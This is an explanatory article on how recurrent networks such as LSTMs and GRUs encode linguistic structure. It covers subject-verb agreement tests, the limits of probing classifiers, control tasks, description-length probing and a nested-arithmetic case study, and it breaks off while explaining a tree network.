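# Where recurrent networks encode linguistic structure, and how they process their input

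## How a recurrent network reads a sentence, and two questions about it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. When the sequence is a sentence, the items are words, and the usual task is language modelling, in which the network assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), were the standard tool for this task for much of the 2010s. Transformers, which can look back at all earlier words directly, have since replaced them for most language modelling, though newer recurrent designs are also in use.

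Training gradually adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next in a text. Any grammar the network learns is stored in those weights, and nobody writes the rules in by hand. We can then ask two questions about the network. The first is what its hidden state contains at a given word, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. The second is how the network put that information into its state, kept it there while reading other words, and used it. An answer to the first question is easily mistaken for an answer to the second.

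### The state update

Write $x_t$ for the vector that stands for word number $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. All recurrent networks have the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $F$, the state update, is the same function at every word. In the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace back to Jeffrey Elman's networks of 1990, $F$ multiplies the old state by one matrix of weights and the new word by another, adds the results and passes each entry of the sum through a squashing function $g$:

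$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

A readout then turns the state into a prediction, $\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$. Multiplying the state by the matrix $V$ gives each vocabulary word a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The readout takes only $h_t$ as input. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, call the hidden state a bottleneck because the network computes its next state without access to the states before $h_t$. If the first noun of a sentence matters ten words later, some information about that noun has to persist through ten applications of $F$.

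Simple recurrent networks are bad at using information from distant words. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" must agree with the plural "flights" even though the singular "airline" is closer. They give two reasons for the difficulty. The same hidden values have to support the current prediction and carry information for later ones. During training, the error signal is also multiplied once for each word it passes back through, which tends to shrink it to zero over long stretches.

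The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, as a protected store. Its update is

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is what the network could write at this word; the network computes it from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and its entries lie between −1 and 1. The other three vectors are gates, with entries between 0 and 1:

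- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value survives. At 1 the value stays whole, at 0 it disappears.
- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows up in $h_t$, where the readout and the next round of gates can use it.

Each gate has its own weights. The forget gate, for example, is $f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the formula includes the old state $h_{t-1}$, the gate can be open or closed for the same word depending on context, so "cars" can overwrite a cell in one sentence but not in another.

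The original design, in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), had no forget gate. Its cell kept its old content at full strength and added to it. An input gate protected the stored content from irrelevant inputs, and an output gate protected the rest of the network from stored content that was not currently relevant. Such a cell can hold information for a thousand steps, but it cannot clear its contents. Gers and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, pointed out that without resets the state may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down, and they added the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself.

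An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, $h_t$ and $c_t$, and "hidden state" refers to both where the difference does not matter. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and carries only one vector. One gate sets what fraction of each old value is kept, and a new candidate value makes up the rest.

### Subject-verb agreement as a test

Take the sentence "the boy near the cars greets". The verb has to be singular because "boy" is singular. The noun right before the verb, "cars", is plural and has no say in the matter, since it belongs to a phrase that modifies "boy". A noun of this kind, which stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is a distractor noun. (Much of the literature says "attractor".)

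Without the distractor, the example would test very little, because a network could get "the boy greets" right by making the verb agree with the most recent noun. With "cars" in between, that rule gives "greet". To get "greets" for the right reason, the network has to treat "boy" as the subject, which depends on the word's place in the structure of the sentence, not its distance from the verb.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a large-scale test. They drew about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, each cut off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases. This low error rate partly reflects how easy most English sentences are, since networks that saw only the nouns,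 in order, were wrong in fewer than 5% of cases.

The most informative sentences are those where the last noun before the verb is a distractor. On these, the LSTM's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, while the most-recent-noun rule fails every time and the nouns-only networks failed on 40% or more. Even with four distractors in a row, the LSTM was right more than 80% of the time. It also relied on function words. When a relative clause contained a single distractor, the LSTM's error rate was 9.9% if a word like "that" introduced the clause ("the landmarks that this article lists here are…") and 25% if the word was missing.

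That LSTM was trained directly on verb number. An LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained only to predict the next word did much worse, falling below chance on the hardest sentences, and they concluded that language modelling alone was not enough. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained recurrent networks as language models in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian and found reliable agreement over long distances, even in grammatical nonsense sentences where meaning could not help. In Italian, where they had human judgments for comparison, the networks were not far behind people.

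Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, then ran the English model on constructed sentences, including some with the pattern of "the boy near the cars greets". The model gave the right verb form the higher probability in 87.2% of sentences with this pattern, against 99.2% when the second noun was singular too, so the distractor causes some errors, but the model is still usually right. Transformers do better still. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, recounts that even a small one such as BERT was nearly perfect on the Linzen sentences, however many distractors they contained. Recurrent networks remain more convenient for studying how a model does this, because everything they remember has to pass through one state.

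### An encoding claim and a processing claim

Hupkes's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, separates the question of whether recurrent networks can process hierarchical structure from the question of how to find out how they do it. Error rates describe only a network's output, so answering the second question requires examining the network's internals. Researchers can make two kinds of claim about these internals.

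Let $z_t$ be some property of the sentence as it stands after word $t$, say the number of its subject. An **encoding claim** says that there is a simple function $g$ such that

$$g(h_t) \approx z_t$$

over some stated range of sentences. It may concern the whole state, one layer, a single unit or a particular word position. The word "simple" matters, since a powerful enough $g$ could work the property out for itself from whatever traces of the words the state contains.

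A **processing claim** is about $F$. It specifies which operations turn the old state and the new word into a state from which the new value $z_t$ can be read. For the boy and the cars, it would have to explain what writes "singular" at "boy", what keeps "cars" from overwriting it, and what makes the stored value affect the choice between "greets" and "greet". In an LSTM, the explanation will refer to particular gates and the weights that open and close them.

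The standard tool for testing claims about what a network encodes is the probe, which early work on recurrent networks usually calls a diagnostic classifier. A researcher trains this separate model to predict $z_t$ from the network's internal activity. To do so, the researcher runs many sentences through the network, saves the states, labels each state with the grammatical number of the sentence's subject, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the held-out sentences, Linzen and Baroni write, a later part of the network that receives the same vector could in principle have access to the information. This result does not show whether that part uses the information.

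To find out whether a network uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to intervene by changing an internal value while the network is running and observing what follows. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit or a larger component, usually by setting it to zero.

If a network reliably scores "greets" above "greet" after "the boy near the cars", that behaviour is nearly enough to show that the network encodes the subject's number at "cars". Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$, so the difference between the two scores is also a weighted sum. The network's own readout is therefore already a linear test for number at that word, and a probe that finds number there adds little to what the behaviour shows. Probes are more informative at earlier words, in lower layers and in single units.

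### Two senses of "how"

A trivially complete answer to "How does the network do agreement?" is that it applies the LSTM equations with the weights it has. This explains nothing, even though every number can be inspected. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes this point in discussing the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Without some interpretation of what the vectors represent, the only thing we can call the network's "algorithm" is the forward pass itself.

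Marr argued that a system which processes information needs description at several levels, each nearly independent of the others. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives four levels. The version now commonly used has three, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. The computational level states the problem and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level gives the representations and steps that approximate the solution. The implementation level covers how weights and units realise those steps. For subject-verb agreement, the problem is to choose the verb form that matches the head of the subject. One algorithm is to store the subject's number and hold it until the verb. Part of the implementation might be a cell whose forget gate stays near 1 because a particular unit drives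 it.

Several algorithms can solve the same problem. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks on spelled-out arithmetic such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". A network could compute each bracket separately and keep the partial results on a stack, in which case its current value after "three" is −1, the value of the innermost bracket. It could instead keep a running total for the whole expression, which is 6 after the same word. Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ, so a probe can distinguish them. In the network that Hupkes and colleagues examined, the running total fitted better, though not exactly.

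They also compared this with a network that is given the expression's tree structure and has to combine the parts in that order. They already knew which operations that network performed and only had to find out how its weights carried them out. With an ordinary recurrent network, both were unknown.

An algorithm can also have several implementations. A network might store the subject's number in one cell, as +1 for singular and −1 for plural. It might instead use separate cells for singular and plural, or a faint pattern across fifty units, none of which matters much alone. A claim about processing can be right about the algorithm and wrong about the implementation, so it has to be clear which level the claim describes.

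### Three cells that store number

The arithmetic case is a friendly one, because the rival algorithms leave different values in the state. They need not. Consider three LSTM cells built by hand, with +1 for singular, −1 for plural and 0 for empty. To write, a cell sets its forget gate to 0 and its input gate to 1, so that the candidate replaces whatever was there. To hold, it does the reverse. (Real gates only approach 0 and 1, which changes nothing here.)

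Cell A stores a value at the subject and keeps it until the verb. Cell B stores a new value at every noun. Cell C stores a value at the first noun and keeps it for the next four words, whatever they are. After that, the next noun overwrites it. The entries below show each cell's contents after each word, and the last row gives the verb form a readout would select from them.

| "the boy near the cars greets" | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
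|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| near | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| the | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| cars | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| *verb form chosen* | greets | greet | greets |

A probe for the subject's number shows that cell B doesn't encode it, because B's content changes to −1 at "cars" while the subject is still singular. B does encode the number of the latest noun, so the value of an encoding claim depends on the choice of $z_t$. No probe can distinguish A from C, because their columns are identical.

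Now make the sentence longer.

| "the boy near the cars behind the trees greets" | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| near | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| the | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| cars | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| behind | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| the | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| trees | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| *verb form chosen* | greets | greet | greet |

C does not update at the next four words, "near", "the", "cars" and "behind". It updates again at "trees", which overwrites the singular. C holds its value for four words regardless of which word is the subject, and it kept the singular in the short sentence because the distractor fell within those four words.

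On the short sentence, A and C have the same contents, and both write at "boy" and hold at "near", "the" and "cars", so recording their gates would not distinguish them. Ablation would not either, since zeroing either cell just before the verb removes the same +1 and harms the prediction equally. They differ in what closes the gates, which in A must be a signal elsewhere in the state that the phrase after "boy" is still open, and in C is a count of words. Further probes could look for these signals, but a network might well contain both a word count and a trace of open phrases and use only one of them to control its gates. To tell A from C, one needs to test a sentence on which they behave differently or examine the weights that feed into the gates.

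Even the longer sentence does not prove that A follows structure. A cell that kept the first noun of the sentence, whether or not it was the subject, would match A in every row of both tables. Telling them apart would take a sentence like "near the cars the boy greets", where the first noun is not the subject. This concern applies to real networks too, since Linzen and Baroni report evidence that LSTM language models are unduly influenced by the first noun even when it is not the head of the subject.

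Trained networks contain units similar to these cells. In the small LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, Unit 46 stored the number of the main subject throughout, much like A, and Unit 27 followed the most recent noun, like B. Unit 1 seemed to follow the grammar on short beginnings. It held the number of "toy" through "the toy of the boys", but in "the toy that the boys" it reset at "that" and switched to the number of "boys", the subject of the new clause. On a longer beginning, "the houses that the man from the office across the street", it gradually stopped reflecting that the words were inside an embedded clause. As far as anyone knows, Unit 1 does not use a timer like C's, but someone who had looked only at the short sentences would have made the same mistake about it.

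Lakretz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that diagnostic classifiers may give insight into which information a network encodes, in which layers and at which time points, but that the approach "only provides indirect evidence about the specific mechanics of linguistic processing". They went on to trace what drives the gates of the units that carry grammatical number in a trained LSTM.

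## What probes can show about hidden states

A property is decodable from part of a network's activity if a probe trained on some sentences can use that activity to predict the property in new sentences, and does so better than it could without the activity. The probe's score also depends on which activations the researcher gives it, what kind of function it may compute, and which sentences are used. "The hidden state encodes the subject's number" is shorthand for a claim that specifies all these choices, and changing any of them can turn a success into a failure.

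### Senses of "where"

A claim about where a network encodes linguistic structure can refer to a layer. Recurrent language models often stack several recurrent layers, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as input. ELMo, the model in many of the experiments below, has a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context (layer 0) and two LSTM layers above it. The LSTMs read each sentence in both directions, so their vectors for a word also reflect the words that follow it, unlike $h_t$ in an ordinary language model.

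"Where" can also mean a unit, which is one entry of the state vector, or a direction, which is a weighted sum of the entries. A linear probe for a two-valued property is trained to find a direction, with weights $w$, such that $w \cdot h_t$ is above a threshold for one value and below it for the other. Every unit is a direction, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, but a direction need not correspond to a single unit. Suppose that $n$ is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, that $p$ is the position of the current word, and that one unit holds $p + n$ and another $p - n$. (Real units would hold scaled-down versions.) A value of 5 in the $p + n$ unit could come from a singular subject at word 4 or a plural one at word 6, so that unit alone doesn't determine whether the subject is singular or plural. The same is true of the $p - n$ unit, but half the difference between the two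 units is a direction that equals $n$ exactly.

A probe that works on states from the verb position supports a claim about that position only. Training one probe on states from all positions is a stricter test than training a separate probe for each, because a single set of weights has to work at every word. Separate probes could all succeed even if the direction encoding the property changed over the sentence. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) describes a software library that can train probes on an LSTM's gates as well as its hidden states.

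### The information argument

The choice of function is the contentious one. It seems sensible to use the most powerful probe one can train, since a weak one may overlook what is there. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defended this policy and followed it to an awkward conclusion. They treat probing as the estimation of mutual information,

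$$I(z; h_t) = H(z) - H(z \mid h_t)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before one sees the state, and $H(z \mid h_t)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty. A better probe therefore gives a closer estimate, and simplicity has no value of its own.

The trouble is that the network computes $h_t$ from the words. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing an input can lose information about a property but cannot add any:

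$$I(z; h_t) \le I(z; x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If no two inputs ever lead to the same state, then the state determines the words and carries as much information about any linguistic property as they do. The state after "the boy near the cars" then contains whether the subject is singular or plural, as well as the number of letters so far, whether the second word has a "b" in it, and anything else one could work out from the words. An unlimited probe would find all of this in any such network, trained or not. As Pimentel and colleagues put it, a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

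One argument for assuming that BERT gives each sentence a unique state is that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved uniqueness for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. They showed that if a model starts with random weights and trains for any finite number of ordinary steps, different texts almost surely get different final states. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

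The proof does not cover recurrent networks, and it is easy to build one that breaks the rule. For example, the hand-built cell A from the previous section holds the same +1 after "the boy" and after "the boy near the cars". In a trained LSTM, it is probably rare for different inputs to produce exactly the same state, but a forget gate close to 0 can shrink the trace of an early word until the computer's arithmetic rounds it away. The inequality still holds, so the state never has more information about the subject's number than the words do.

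What makes a state useful is that some information in it is easier to get at than it was in the words. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document, which has exactly as much mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does. Mutual information allows unlimited work, including breaking the code. They use a measure that limits the work by restricting the probe to a family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

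$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h_t) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h_t](z)\right]$$

The usable information in a state, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which access to the state lowers the loss of the best probe in a family $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the argument of Pimentel and colleagues applies. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message increases the information usable by a reader without the key, and a state update can increase the information usable by a linear probe.

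Ease of extraction affected the results of Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments. They compared how much information about parts of speech they could extract from BERT's vectors and from fastText's, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's contextual vectors can't contain less of this information. But the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of eleven languages, because a probe with limited training data can't extract all the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one.

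A hidden state can uniquely identify its text and still be hard to turn back into that text. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that tries vocabulary words at each position until the resulting state matches the given one. It needs the states at every position, and they leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the last state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which attempts a similar inversion for GPT-2, also concludes that the difficulty is computing the answer efficiently, since a unique answer exists.

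A claim that a hidden state encodes some property should specify the family of probes used to test it. The equations of a recurrent network give a reason to use linear probes, because the readout, each gate and the candidate all begin by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix. The next operation could therefore extract anything that a linear probe can extract from $h_t$.

### Control tasks

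Even a linear probe can memorise a lot. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe that assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags has about 46,000 weights. Most English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from the state and has memorised its usual tag will score well even if the state contains no grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag, and they gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Cars" might always be a preposition. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the random ones. On ELMo's first LSTM layer they found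 the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The big nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty on the meaningless one. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's structure, the large probe was more accurate on random behaviour (93.0%) than on the real structure (92.3%). But nonlinear probes were also the most accurate on the real task, even after tuning for selectivity, so ELMo may encode some information about syntax in a form that simpler probes miss.

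Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise a probe for doing it well. They add that the random tags lack the ambiguity of real ones, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. This is a fair complaint against choosing probes by selectivity alone, but selectivity is still useful as a warning. A probe that can assign arbitrary tags to words with 92.8% accuracy would have done well on a wide range of states, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about this one.

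Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity is more than five points higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy might come from word identities, which are easier to read there. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this two years later by giving the probe both the hidden state and the context-free vectors of layer 0. They then subtracted the performance of a probe given layer 0 alone, to measure only what the state added.

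Conditional probing gives a probe both the hidden state and layer 0, whereas the usual comparison trains a separate probe on each. In the usual comparison, the first LSTM layer had 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than layer 0, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still added more than the second, but half the original gap between them was due to word identity. Conditional probing is useful wherever a later layer may have dropped information that an earlier layer still contains.

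A control task can rule out only the shortcut it imitates, and position is an obvious shortcut in a series of states. If every test sentence follows the pattern "the boy near the cars greets", a distractor noun has always appeared by the fifth word, so a probe can detect whether there has been a distractor just by counting words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem in two current transformers. Its probes predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into a run, and states at early positions do so more often than states at late ones.

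One control in that study gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control. For the singular and plural states of an LSTM, the same shuffling would show whether a probe detects grammatical number or only position in the sentence.

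A probe can be selective against random word labels and still depend on position, sentence length or some other regularity in the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore claims a little too much when it still presents control tasks as the answer to doubts about probe accuracy and treats high selectivity as a sign that the state genuinely encodes the property.

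### Description length

A probe's accuracy does not reflect how large the probe is or how much data it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that reflects both. In their setup, Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe $p$, sending the label $y_j$ would take $-\log_2 p(y_j \mid h_j)$ bits. That is one bit if the probe gives the label a probability of one half, and close to zero if the probability is near one. But Bob does not have the probe, so the length of the message must also account for it.

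Their online code pays without sending any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on these, which gives them identical copies, and Alice uses it to compress the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far, continue to 0.4%, and roughly double the amount each time until Bob has all the labels. For $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

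$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If the property has a simple relation to the states, the probe is good after a few examples and most of the message is cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it stays poor for a long time and the bits pile up.

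Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a nonlinear probe. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This is expected because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. Accuracy therefore wrongly suggests that layer 0 encodes random tags better than real ones. Code length ranked the real tags above the random ones for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy got the order wrong for eight. Changing only the random seed could also change how accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2.

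A second way of counting, which includes the probe's weights directly in the total, gave much the same results and also pruned unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, 55 and 35 units remained in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Measuring description length still requires choosing a probe family, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, but the results depend on that choice much less than accuracy does. A short code is good evidence that the state encodes the property in a simple way, but not that any part of the network uses that encoding.

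### Untrained networks and input-only guesses

A further check is to run the same probe on a network with untrained recurrent layers. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes on this network reached 95.7% on part of speech, in a slightly different setup from the one above, compared with 97.8% for the trained first layer and 91.3% for the word vectors alone. Random recurrent layers therefore close most of the gap between the word vectors and the trained layer. They mix neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can learn to use this mixture.

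Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, ran LSTMs on nested arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), with every result reduced to its last digit. They probed the final state for properties including the expression's value and its depth, which is the number of levels of brackets in its tree. The scores are correlations between the predicted and true quantities.

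| LSTM | Value | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Trained to compute the value | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Trained to compute the depth | −0.03 | 1.00 |

Probes recover depth with a score of 0.70 from the network trained on values and 0.80 from the untrained LSTM. The first score alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned to track the structure of its input on the way to the answer. Deeper expressions tend to be longer and have more brackets, and even random weights leave traces of this in the hidden states. The network's information about the value, by contrast, comes entirely from training.

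Chrupała and Alishahi warn against subtracting a probe's score on an untrained network from its score on a trained one and treating the difference as what the network learned. The trained network may encode the same property in a completely different way, and the subtraction would then cancel out something that training did produce. The untrained score is better read as a sign of how little a given probe score means.

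An input-only baseline leaves out the network, so the probe predicts from the text alone. A state-tracking test from 2026 shows how much difference this can make. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small transformer, processed about 4,000 made-up transcripts of login sessions. At each event, a linear probe classified the session into one of six situations: logged in, logged out with zero, one or two failed attempts, locked, or in breach of a rule. The transcripts never stated the situation outright.

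The probe was right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common situation gives 20%, but guessing from the transcript alone, with no access to the model's activity, gives 76.9%, so the activity adds only about 12 points. A more telling comparison used only cases in which the same events in another order would have led to a different situation. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, where no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%.

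The probe failed to separate "two failures" from "locked", which takes a third failure. On the cases where order matters, it was right about this pair 50.8% of the time, and it did not do meaningfully better at any layer. This shows that linear probes could not recover the count, but not that the count is missing from the state. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the state almost surely identifies the whole transcript, including the count.

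In a second check, two new probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the model had encoded a definite but wrong count, both probes should have produced that count, so their outputs in these cases seem to have been guesses.

Findings about transformers may not carry over to recurrent networks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that transformers collect the relevant information at the last word, once the question is clear, rather than tracking the situation word by word. Even if a probe finds no count halfway through the input, a transformer may still produce one later by looking back at earlier words, which a recurrent network cannot do.

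### A series of states: nested arithmetic

A single probe score shows that a property is present at some point. Hupkes and colleagues used a series of probe scores to test which procedure a network follows. Their arithmetic language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for "plus" and "minus", and for the two brackets, which enclose every operation. An expression with nine numbers has 33 symbols. They trained 20 GRUs, each with only 15 hidden units, to compute the value of expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Most of the GRUs generalised well, and their error grew slowly with length. They then analysed the best one.

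The two candidate procedures, described earlier, are a recursive strategy, which evaluates each bracket separately, and a cumulative one, which keeps a running total. At an opening bracket, the recursive strategy puts the current result and operator on a stack and starts again from 0. At a closing bracket, it takes them off the stack and combines them with what it has just computed.

The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, and its mode records which of the two to do. A "minus" flips the mode and a "plus" leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the mode and the matching closing bracket restores it, so both strategies need a stack, but only the recursive one has to store earlier results.

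Here are both at work on "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", which equals −1.

| Symbol | Recursive: current value | Recursive: results put aside | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | add |
| five | 5 | 0 | 5 | add |
| minus | 5 | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | subtract |
| two | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | subtract |
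| minus | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | add |
| three | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | add |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| plus | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| seven | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | add |

The cumulative total after "three" is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because two minus signs apply to the three and make it positive.

Hupkes and colleagues first looked at single units. Two of the fifteen changed sharply whenever the mode changed, but the output layer gave almost no weight to one of them, and the plots did not show whether the network computed the mode or merely had units that correlated with it. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each column of values from the whole state. A linear probe can detect a quantity spread over many units, and it is too weak to do the arithmetic itself.

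On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted series correlated with the true series at 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive value. The mode was also easy to decode, with probe accuracy between 0.98 and 1.0 for expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 for those with nine.

This design is controlled because the states, expressions and type of probe are the same for both strategies, and only the target values differ. It does not show how much of the running total a probe could find in an untrained GRU. The untrained LSTM in Chrupała and Alishahi's experiment had a near-zero value score, but that does not answer the question, because reducing every result to its last digit makes the value much harder for a linear probe to read than a plain sum.

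The cumulative strategy also fits the GRU poorly on right-branching expressions, such as (8 − (3 − (2 − 1))), where all the closing brackets come last. These expressions should be easy for the strategy, because by the time it would have to restore a mode there are no numbers left to add. But the probes for the strategy were poor on them and excellent on left-branching expressions, such as (((8 − 3) − 2) − 1), where all the opening brackets come first. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

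On a purely left-branching expression, the recursive value and the cumulative total are identical at every symbol, so the cumulative account fits best where it makes the same predictions as the recursive one. Only expressions with some right-branching can separate the two accounts, and the correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 suggest that ordinary mixed expressions do. Neither account describes the processing of purely right-branching expressions well.

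Relying too heavily on the operator right before each number could produce such a pattern. In a left-branching expression, that operator determines whether the number is added or subtracted, but in a right-branching one, this depends on all the minus signs so far. A network with this bias would do well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones. Hupkes and colleagues left the cause to further research.

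They also noted that the series the probe read from the GRU was smooth and changed at every symbol, whereas the cumulative total stays constant through brackets and operators and jumps at each number. They took this to mean that the network integrates information more gradually than the cumulative strategy describes. The strategy is therefore only a rough description of what the GRU does. It is accurate enough to rule out a stack of separate results as the GRU's usual method, but too coarse to predict its errors.

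### A network explained from its weights

For the tree network in the same study, Hupkes and colleagues could explain the operation itself. This network, which is given the bracket structure, applies one function, over and over, to combine a left part, an operator and a right part. Each word or phrase is a vector with just two entries, so every step fits on a flat plot. The function is

$$p = \tanh(W_L\, x_{\text{left}} + W_M\, x_{\text{op}} + W_R\, x_{\text{right}} + b)$$

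where each $W$ is a two-by-two matrix. They trained eight such networks to say which of two expressions has the larger value, or whether the values are equal. Six were right 98 to 99% of the time, and two never got beyond chance. The explanation of a successful one has three steps.

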